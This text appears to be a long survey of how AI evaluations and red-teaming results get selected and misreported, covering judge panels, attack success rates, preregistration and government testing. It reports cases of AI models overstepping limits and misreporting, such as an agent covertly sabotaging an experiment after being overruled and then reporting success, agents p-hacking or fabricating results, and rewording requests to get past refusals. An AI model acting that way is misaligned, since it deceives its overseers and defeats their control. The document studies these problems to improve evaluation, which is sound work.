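Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim included a control in which the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. Han and Kim measured agreement between judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works with several raters and graded scores. They also compared the panel's scores with existing human ratings. The table shows the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals in brackets. The measure of agreement with people differs from row to row, so the sizes of the changes in the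 last column aren't comparable.

| Material | Agreement between judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Conversations about general topics | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the increase in agreement between judges on the news summaries was significant. The control edits produced little of that increase, so disagreement was a good way to find the clauses that the judges read differently. But the panel's scores didn't get detectably closer to the experts' scores. On all three sets of material, the panel agreed slightly less with people after edits to the disputed clauses than after edits to random ones, though each difference could be due to chance.

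Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. If a clause has two reasonable readings, the editor can get all the judges to adopt the same one, but it has no information about which one the human raters had in mind. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to resolve them.

The test could have missed a small improvement in accuracy, and it was weak for the medical conversations, where the edited clauses applied to only 15% of the items. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have favoured wording that those judges would read in the same way. The edited rubric also did not make every judge more consistent across repeated runs. On the news summaries, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its score between runs in 8.6% of comparisons under the original rubric and 11.3% under the edited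 one.

Two incidents before the main test show why a record should include more than verdicts. One medical criterion is met only if a response asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response made up of such questions failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake but returned only a score, so the team couldn't tell whether the cause was the same. The team also replaced a Gemini judge that kept returning badly formatted answers, and later traced the fault to how Google's bulk-processing service handled the requests. Without that discovery, the team would have recorded a software problem as a fault in the model.

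### Real errors that the checks rejected

Fox's team tested its panel's accuracy by having two clinicians review samples without knowing the panel's decisions. A physician on the team, who had designed the panel, upheld 20 of 21 findings. An independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. This suggests that few of the published findings are false.

The two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidates that the panel had rejected, and judged all of them to be genuine failures. The physician reviewed nine and the independent clinician the other four. All 13 came from a group of 1,697 candidates that the panel had rated highly important but still rejected. The sample is small, and the independent clinician's four candidates involved only three consultations. But if even half of the 1,697 are genuine, the panel rejected more genuine failures than it published. The panel's error rate for the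 scribes is best read as a minimum.

Another possibility is that clinicians tend to accept any error they are shown. The two together rejected only one of 46 items, and the samples contained no deliberately false ones. The physician was less accepting when asked in another session whether ten rejected omissions should have counted, and considered eight of the rejections fair and abstained on the other two. In that session, the physician mostly saw only part of each note and answered a different question, so the wording of an instruction may affect people as well as models.

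A rejection can also depend on a rule that readers wouldn't expect. A model examined 40 omissions that the panel had rejected and attributed ten of the rejections to the missing fact appearing elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads only the medication list would still miss a drug mentioned elsewhere in the note.

Fox and colleagues work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the audit, and they published their prompts, the panel's verdicts and evidence from the transcripts for every finding. The scribes' terms of service kept them from publishing the notes, so readers can't check a finding against the full note.

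*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) studied a check on an AI security-testing agent that looks for faults in deliberately flawed practice software. A second model compares each of the agent's findings with the recorded evidence, and ordinary code enforces the verdict. In a preregistered test, ten runs included this check and ten left it out. With the check, the system rejected a median of two findings per run before the report, compared with zero without it. A separate model, which wasn't told which runs had included the check, then judged the reported findings. The median share it considered true was 47.1% with the check and 35.3% without.

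A second preregistered test, with 40 runs, separated the effect of the verifying model from that of the fixed rules. The rules alone rejected no false findings, so the improvement came from the model. The rules did make the system's decisions easier to enforce and audit. In the ten runs that used both, the stage kept 76 of the 81 proposed findings that the separate model classified as true, or 93.8%. Moutesidis had required at least 90% with 95% confidence, and the result fell short because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%.

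The published rates imply that these ten runs also produced 62 false findings, of which the system rejected 14. The other five of its 19 rejections therefore removed real findings, and 48 false findings remained. In one case, the verifier rejected a real finding for lack of evidence because automatic redaction had hidden the passage it needed to quote.

These accuracy figures depend on a model that may share the errors of the agent and the verifier, because all three come from the same family. A planned human review had not yet taken place. Epstein gives an example of a shared error from a separate medical benchmark. Eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI auditor agreed with them rather than with the original source.

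### Evaluators who want a particular result

Moutesidis's pilot study shows how researchers can arrive at a welcome result without intending to. It compared five versions of the system with three runs each, and the first write-up called its main comparison "clean". Moutesidis then instructed a model to attack the analysis, and the main conclusions did not hold up. The scoring rules had been written after the runs and fitted the titles of the findings in them. Correcting how the pilot packaged its evidence moved the full system from the worst score of the five to the best. Every run of the full system had outscored every run without the verifier, but with three runs each, chance alone separates two versions this completely in one of every ten comparisons, and five versions allow ten comparisons. The write-up had also counted a run without a safety measurement as safe.

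Moutesidis reported these problems and preregistered the later experiments. This is a good example of disclosure, but it doesn't show how preregistration would affect an evaluator who wanted to hide something.

The most direct evidence that people are tempted to search for favourable results comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes employees who wanted positive results and asked an AI agent to help find them. One asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. Another wanted a valid reason to remove a particular date because that would make the result significant. In a number of sessions the agent went along with such requests, for instance by recommending that employees remove readings from unfavourable days. The paper also cites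 an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which rewording a request got past coding agents' refusals to p-hack.

The company now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or time periods, exclusions proposed after the results, and extensions of a running test, which it can do because the employees made their requests in writing. Someone who works alone, tries several judges and deletes the extra runs leaves no such record. The paper recommends basing product launch decisions on the measures, success criteria and duration fixed before the test, which is the same commitment researchers make when they preregister an evaluation.

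*AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a 2026 study, tested where a preference enters an analysis. The researchers prompted two coding agents to confirm a hypothesis and compared the results with ordinary runs. One agent kept its statistical threshold, and its share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% in ordinary runs to 5.0% in prompted ones. The other changed its verdicts more than its estimates. It left out an explicit rule for reaching a verdict in 12 of 20 prompted plans, compared with nine of 20 ordinary ones, a small difference. But at least ten of those 12 prompted runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with two of the nine ordinary runs without a rule. A plan that fixes the analysis but not the verdict rule would still let a preference affect the verdict.

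AI agents don't always select favourable results when nobody asks them to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), seven of 11 people expected an AI research agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. The team read the agent's raw outputs and code and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative findings. These findings come from only two case studies, and other tests have had worse results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

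Reviewers may not notice selection if they see only the final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. An independent AI review of the methods passed 86% of their reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. In an earlier study, 42 teams of human researchers had analysed the same immigration data, and the estimates differed between researchers with different political views. The agents reproduced 72% of that gap. The paper proposes having agents run and log many plausible analyses, so that readers can see where the published one falls among them.

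## Red-teaming and government safety testing

Red-teamers look for failures by adjusting a scenario until the model does something harmful, then publish the transcripts in which it did so most clearly. Selecting results this way is part of the job, since a developer can't fix a fault that nobody has found. But readers are misled if they treat the published transcripts as a sample of how the model usually behaves.

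A long enough search will turn up even rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a red-teamer who tries 200 scenarios once each has an 87% chance of getting at least one striking transcript. At a rate of 20%, a striking transcript is practically certain. A single published example looks the same in both cases, so readers also need to know how many attempts the red-teamer made.

### From a transcript to a rate

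*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, describes four ways AI agents misbehaved in simulated workplaces. The team invented situations in which an agent could do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts. When a transcript gave compelling evidence of misbehaviour, it became a case study. The team also ran its scenario 20 times on each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the outcomes.

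In one case study, Gemini 3.1 Pro works for a fictional research team and objects to an experiment on another model. The team overrules it. Gemini then secretly replaces a data file with zeros, so that the experiment runs without having any effect, and reports success. It admits what it did only when the project leader asks directly.

In 20 runs of this scenario, Gemini interfered without permission 19 times and hid it 11 times. Kimi K2.6 hid one intervention. The other ten models hid none in their 200 runs, although several often interfered openly. With only 20 runs per model, these rates are rough. The 95% interval for Gemini's rate of hidden interventions is about 34% to 74%, and a model that hid none could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

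Repeating the scenario removes the luck of a single run, but the scenario was still selected. Lynch and colleagues developed it by testing versions mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another version might have led a different model to hide its actions, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. The comparison between Gemini and Opus 4.5 is probably the fairest, because the team searched for failures in both. Opus 4.5 interfered openly in eight runs but never covertly. To rank all twelve models fairly, the team would have to search about as much for failures in each.

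The team also had to choose which of Gemini's transcripts to feature, and it picked one in which Gemini did not remark that it might be in a test. This makes the example more convincing but less typical, since Gemini made such a remark in 12 of the 20 runs. The choice doesn't seem to have exaggerated the problem, because Gemini hid its actions in 7 of the 12 runs with the remark and 4 of the 8 without it.

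In another scenario, a startup founder asks an agent to help close the company while hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a misleading notice and deleted the record of the payment. In a second, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, then found stronger evidence of fraud and, against the founder's instructions, warned the investors. A writer who quoted only one of these runs could portray the model as an accomplice, a careful assistant or an uncontrollable informer. Lynch and colleagues describe all three and have published every transcript from their experiments, so readers can look for others.

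### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report Anthropic's results for four OpenAI models and two of its own. They write that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" and that no single team can explore all the useful ideas.

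A version of Claude acted as the auditor. It held about 1,250 long conversations with each model, starting from 250 short descriptions of situations to explore. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations without seeing which model had taken part, except in rare cases where the model named itself. Bowman and colleagues call the 250 starting points "fairly arbitrary" and say the absolute scores are therefore meaningless, but they think clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour.

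This is reasonable for large differences, but several other choices affected the comparison. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time, because its software didn't support that model. It tested the Claude models without extended reasoning, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. The auditor could also steer a scenario towards a particular outcome. In one, a model controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were receiving far more water than slums. The auditor then placed a list of press contacts among the files, and the model emailed the reporters. Bowman and colleagues call the addition "somewhat gratuitous", and it makes the transcript weaker evidence of what the model would do without such a hint.

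Even in its own tests, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, though it found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

OpenAI published its report on the same day. The two reports don't replicate each other, because each company chose which of its in-house tests to run on the other's models. Anthropic concentrated on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and misuse. OpenAI tested how the Claude models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, factual questions and opportunities to scheme. A stronger design would have had both companies run the same tests on all the models, so that readers could see whether the conclusions depended on which company ran the tests.

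### The argument about anecdotes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised the evidence used in research on scheming. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The researchers argued that research on scheming risks repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape research relied too heavily on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory.

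In a well-known anecdote from the period, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan or just named two things in view. The anecdote can't show which she did, and neither can more anecdotes that researchers have picked because they are impressive.

Red-teamers can reply that a single case is enough for some purposes. If a developer claims that its agent never falsifies records, one genuine transcript of it doing so refutes the claim. The transcript also gives engineers something specific to fix. But it doesn't show how often the agent falsifies records or why. Evaluators need a count of all the runs to estimate the frequency. To identify the motive, they need to compare runs that differ in one feature of the scenario, such as whether the agent has a reason to object to its task.

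Lynch and colleagues partly answer the criticism by reporting counts, using neighbouring runs and publishing transcripts. Their account of the models' motives is still open to criticism. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which they acknowledge may not reflect how it reached its decision, and they can't rule out that a model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

### Comparing attack success rates

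Red-teamers often summarise many attempts as an attack success rate and use it to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often doesn't support such claims, because many of the comparisons are between different quantities or rely on poor measurements.

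The judge is one source of trouble, since three judges gave rates of 12%, 20% and 31% for the same 100 transcripts in the earlier example. The number of attempts can matter even more. Some evaluators try each forbidden request once, while others try it many times and count a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the rate after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

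| Attempts per request | Model complies 2% of the time, judge makes no errors | Model never complies, judge wrongly flags 1% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |

The second column shows three very different success rates for the same model. The third shows that repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, so a model that never complies appears to fail on most requests. Real attempts on the same request are not fully independent, so the increase is smaller in practice.

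A model's attack success rate also depends on the mix of requests in the test set. Suppose a model always refuses to help with weapons but writes an insult half the time when asked. If 10% of the requests are for insults and the rest are for help with weapons, its rate is 5%. If 80% are for insults, its rate is 40%, and the same model looks eight times as dangerous.

The format of the questions can change which model looks safest. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of safety benchmarks, found that GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of five models when the questions were multiple-choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the least sycophantic when the same questions were open-ended. The two formats also used different scoring methods, which may explain part of the change.

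A comparison of two models needs the same requests, number of attempts and judge for both, and attacks developed with similar effort against each. If red-teamers spend a month developing an attack on one model and then try it unchanged on another, the first model is likely to look less safe for that reason alone.

### How much a red-team result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a high attack success rate is not what makes a red-team procedure informative. The procedure has to succeed more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones. Let q₁ be its probability of success against an unsafe model and q₀ its probability of success against an acceptable one. If the procedure fails in n independent trials, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

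[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If a second attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure lowers the odds by only a third. A success with the second attack would barely change the odds, because it was likely whether or not the model was unsafe. Both attacks have the same success rate against unsafe models, so an evaluator who reports only that figure omits the success rate against acceptable models, which readers need to interpret the result.

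Kaur recommends measuring q₁ by trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories often build such models but seldom report the success rate. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable.

The number of trials is also easy to exaggerate. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. The same problem can occur with fixed prompts. Anthropic's document on Claude 2 reported a harmful response to four of 328 prompts (1.2%), but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, because the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses.

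Kaur also calculates what evaluators can learn from a fixed set of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one twice the other, and works out how the test result changes the odds in favour of the higher one.

| Failure rates compared | Odds multiplied by, after no failures | Odds multiplied by, after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
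| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

In the first row, one failure is reassuring because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times on average. In the other rows, one failure counts against the model, and a clean result means little. If an evaluator reports a single failure without the number of prompts, readers therefore cannot tell whether the result is reassuring.

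If a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for rude replies but not for help with biological weapons. The limit assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will send, and neither is likely. Many benchmark prompts are variations on a few templates, so 520 of them may contain no more information than about 150 independent ones.

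Kaur proposes that evaluators publish the exact numbers of trials and failures, the unit they counted and the procedure's success rate on a known unsafe model. They should also register the harm categories, sampling method and decision criteria in advance.

### The international joint testing exercise

Government institutes face the same difficulties when they test models together. In 2024, ten members, including the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run several joint exercises. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods, and the organisers did not name the models.

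One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, while others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction or an easily overlooked risk, such as a password in a text the agent was supposed to post. Two judge models and human annotators marked each attempt pass or fail.

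| | Range across languages |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, Model A | 33% to 57% |
| Pass rate, Model B | 14% to 35% |
| Human–judge discrepancy, Model C | 15% to 36% |
| Human–judge discrepancy, Model D | 23% to 41% |

The discrepancy rate is the share of tasks on which a judge and the human annotators gave different pass or fail verdicts. Some discrepancies arose because the judge misunderstood the task. For example, one task was to move money from stolen accounts, which the judges classified as harmless. In other cases, the agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Humans failed the agent for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

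The official pass rate used only human labels, so the human verdict settled every discrepancy. The organisers also kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that they wouldn't influence the annotators, a change made after feedback on the previous exercise. Using only human labels is a clear rule that prevents anyone from picking the more convenient judge, but it assumes that the human label is right. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that annotators sometimes disagreed about the same behaviour. Annotators also refined the definitions of safe behaviour through discussion while they were labelling, so the standard may have changed.

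The treatment of unclear cases could also affect the figures. Annotators could mark a task as "NA" if, for instance, a technical fault made it impossible to assess. The published formulas include these tasks in the total for the pass rate but not for the discrepancy rate. Suppose that annotators pass 60 of 156 tasks, fail 80 and mark 16 as NA. The pass rate is 38% by the published formula and 43% if the NA tasks are left out. The judges had no NA option, so they had to give a verdict even on tasks that annotators marked NA.

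A low pass rate doesn't always mean dangerous behaviour. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or, in some cases, by not managing to use its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend separate pass rates for different kinds of task. They also suggest that evaluators agree on the ambiguous tasks before labelling starts. The exercise ran each model only once per language, so it didn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

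A discrepancy rate can also be low when a judge misses most of the harmful items. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) reports a small pilot in which a model judged 54 responses, few of which Reynolds had labelled as risky. The judge matched none of the risk labels exactly, and always answering "no risk" would have produced higher overall agreement. Evaluators should therefore report agreement separately for the items that people consider harmful.

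In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, two other models tried each of 79 tasks ten times. One of them solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but failed them on others. Its score would be much higher if one success in ten counted as solving a task than if the evaluators averaged all ten attempts.

### A preregistered study with failed predictions

Different institutes can get different results even when the answers are easy to check. In the Network's first exercise, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same mathematics test with the same prompting method, and their scores differed. The institutes traced the differences to how their software read the answers and how much text it let the model write. Gringras describes this exercise in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* and gives it as the reason for the study of safety benchmarks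 mentioned above.

Gringras tested the effect of scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work, by giving six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent them to separate copies of the model and combined the answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and main analysis in advance.

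A judge model scored about a fifth of the responses after software removed signs of which model and scaffold had produced them. A fixed program scored the rest against an answer key, so those responses did not need blinding. Most of the predictions failed.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A critic makes models less sycophantic | Confirmed: non-sycophantic answers rose by 2.1 points |
| Scaffolds make models answer "unknown" more often on a bias test | Not confirmed: true with a critic but not with step-by-step reasoning |
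| A critic makes models refuse more harmless requests | Not confirmed: refusals rose from 30.9% to 32.0%, which could be chance |
| Scaffolds don't affect answers to factual questions | Wrong: map-reduce lowered truthful answers from 83.5% to 64.2% |
| Safety falls steadily as scaffolds become more complex | Wrong: it fell sharply, but only with map-reduce |

Without registration, Gringras could have presented the map-reduce result as the expected one and left out the rest. Map-reduce also usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, so part of the drop in measured safety probably came from this change in the test.

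Averages across models would have hidden some large effects. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer could truthfully cite either result as evidence about the scaffold. Gringras also found that scoring responses with a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

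Registration did not prevent mistakes in the data. Several figures changed between the version Gringras posted in February 2026 and the October revision.

| | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, without and with a critic | 16.1% and 13.9% | 30.9% and 32.0% |
| Gap between question formats on the bias test | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |
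| Reliability of a combined safety score (0 to 1) | 0.000 | 0.251 |
| Effect of map-reduce on measured safety | −7.3 points | −7.3 points |

The October version accounts for all 2,696 excluded responses. Of these, 2,000 came from a different Gemini model than intended, and 625 were empty. Gringras made some of these exclusions after seeing results, but a response from the wrong model is invalid regardless of its content. The revision also corrects the claim that a follow-up experiment used new questions. All 600 had appeared in the main study. Readers can see these corrections because both versions and the registered plan are dated.

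A conflict of interest remains because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The effect of map-reduce was smaller without Opus, at −5.6 points, but still clear. Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using another model.

### Official guidance

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses several problems that make selective reporting easy. It recommends that evaluators who adjust a prompt or setting document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results, and also record the settings they tried and discarded. As with the winner's curse, the recommended remedy is to use separate sets of questions, in this case three: a handful for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30%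 for the reported result.

The guide says evaluators should check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample and keep a log of its decisions. They may also use several judges and calculate how well the judges agree. The guide calls preregistration best practice, which it describes as approving the experiments and draft reports of the results before the evaluators get access to the model.

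These recommendations would help red-teamers, but the guide covers automated tests of what models can do, mostly with existing question sets. It excludes adversarial testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. Lynch's scenarios and the Network's own exercise on fraud and leaks are therefore largely outside its scope. An evaluator who follows the guide would have a good record of discarded prompts, but no rule for how many scenarios to disclose alongside a striking transcript.

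The guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Network takes three principles from it: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use and costs should stay reasonable. To make results comparable, the guide recommends always scoring different models with the same criteria and graders, but it allows a different prompt for each model if the aim is to find out the best it can do. A draft of NIST AI 800-2 was open for public comment until March 31, 2026, and Gringras argued that it should call for results in both question formats.

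*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network (another abbreviation for the same network), appeared on a Canadian government website and recommends transparency by default. It says evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the exact model and settings, the method, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. If a model did the judging, they should publish its version and prompt and say to what extent people checked its verdicts.

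### Dangerous details and unwelcome results

The Canadian post also advises evaluators to practise "selective disclosure", which sounds like selective reporting but has a different purpose. It names three kinds of material to withhold:

- question sets that contain dangerous information, such as how to make weapons
- jailbreak methods that would help attackers
- test questions that developers could use to train future models

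Testers can withhold different amounts of detail from different audiences. The public might get a general description of a jailbreak, while the developer gets the full method and a trusted government institute gets enough to check the work.

These are good reasons to withhold a prompt or a transcript, but they rarely justify withholding a result. Reporting that a model failed on 17 of 100 attempts doesn't tell an attacker how to repeat the failures. A useful check is whether the evaluator would have withheld the same material if the result had been favourable. A working recipe for a poison, for example, would be withheld either way because it is dangerous whatever the result.

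Safety can be a reason to withhold transcripts, but not to exclude them from the reported rate. Suppose that 9 of the 17 transcripts that the majority called harmful in the earlier example contain working instructions. The team can keep those nine private, still report a rate of 17%, and note that it withheld nine transcripts for safety reasons. If it also removes them from the calculation, it will report 8 of 91, or 9%.

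The Canadian list of what to publish does not specifically include models, judges or runs that an evaluator tried and dropped. Red-teamers could report these without revealing any methods by stating how many scenarios they tried, how many attempts they made on each model and which judges they used. They could also publish a hash of the material they withhold before the run, and let an independent institute compare the private log with the published totals. The institute would need the complete log, because an evaluator could otherwise withhold unwelcome runs from it too.
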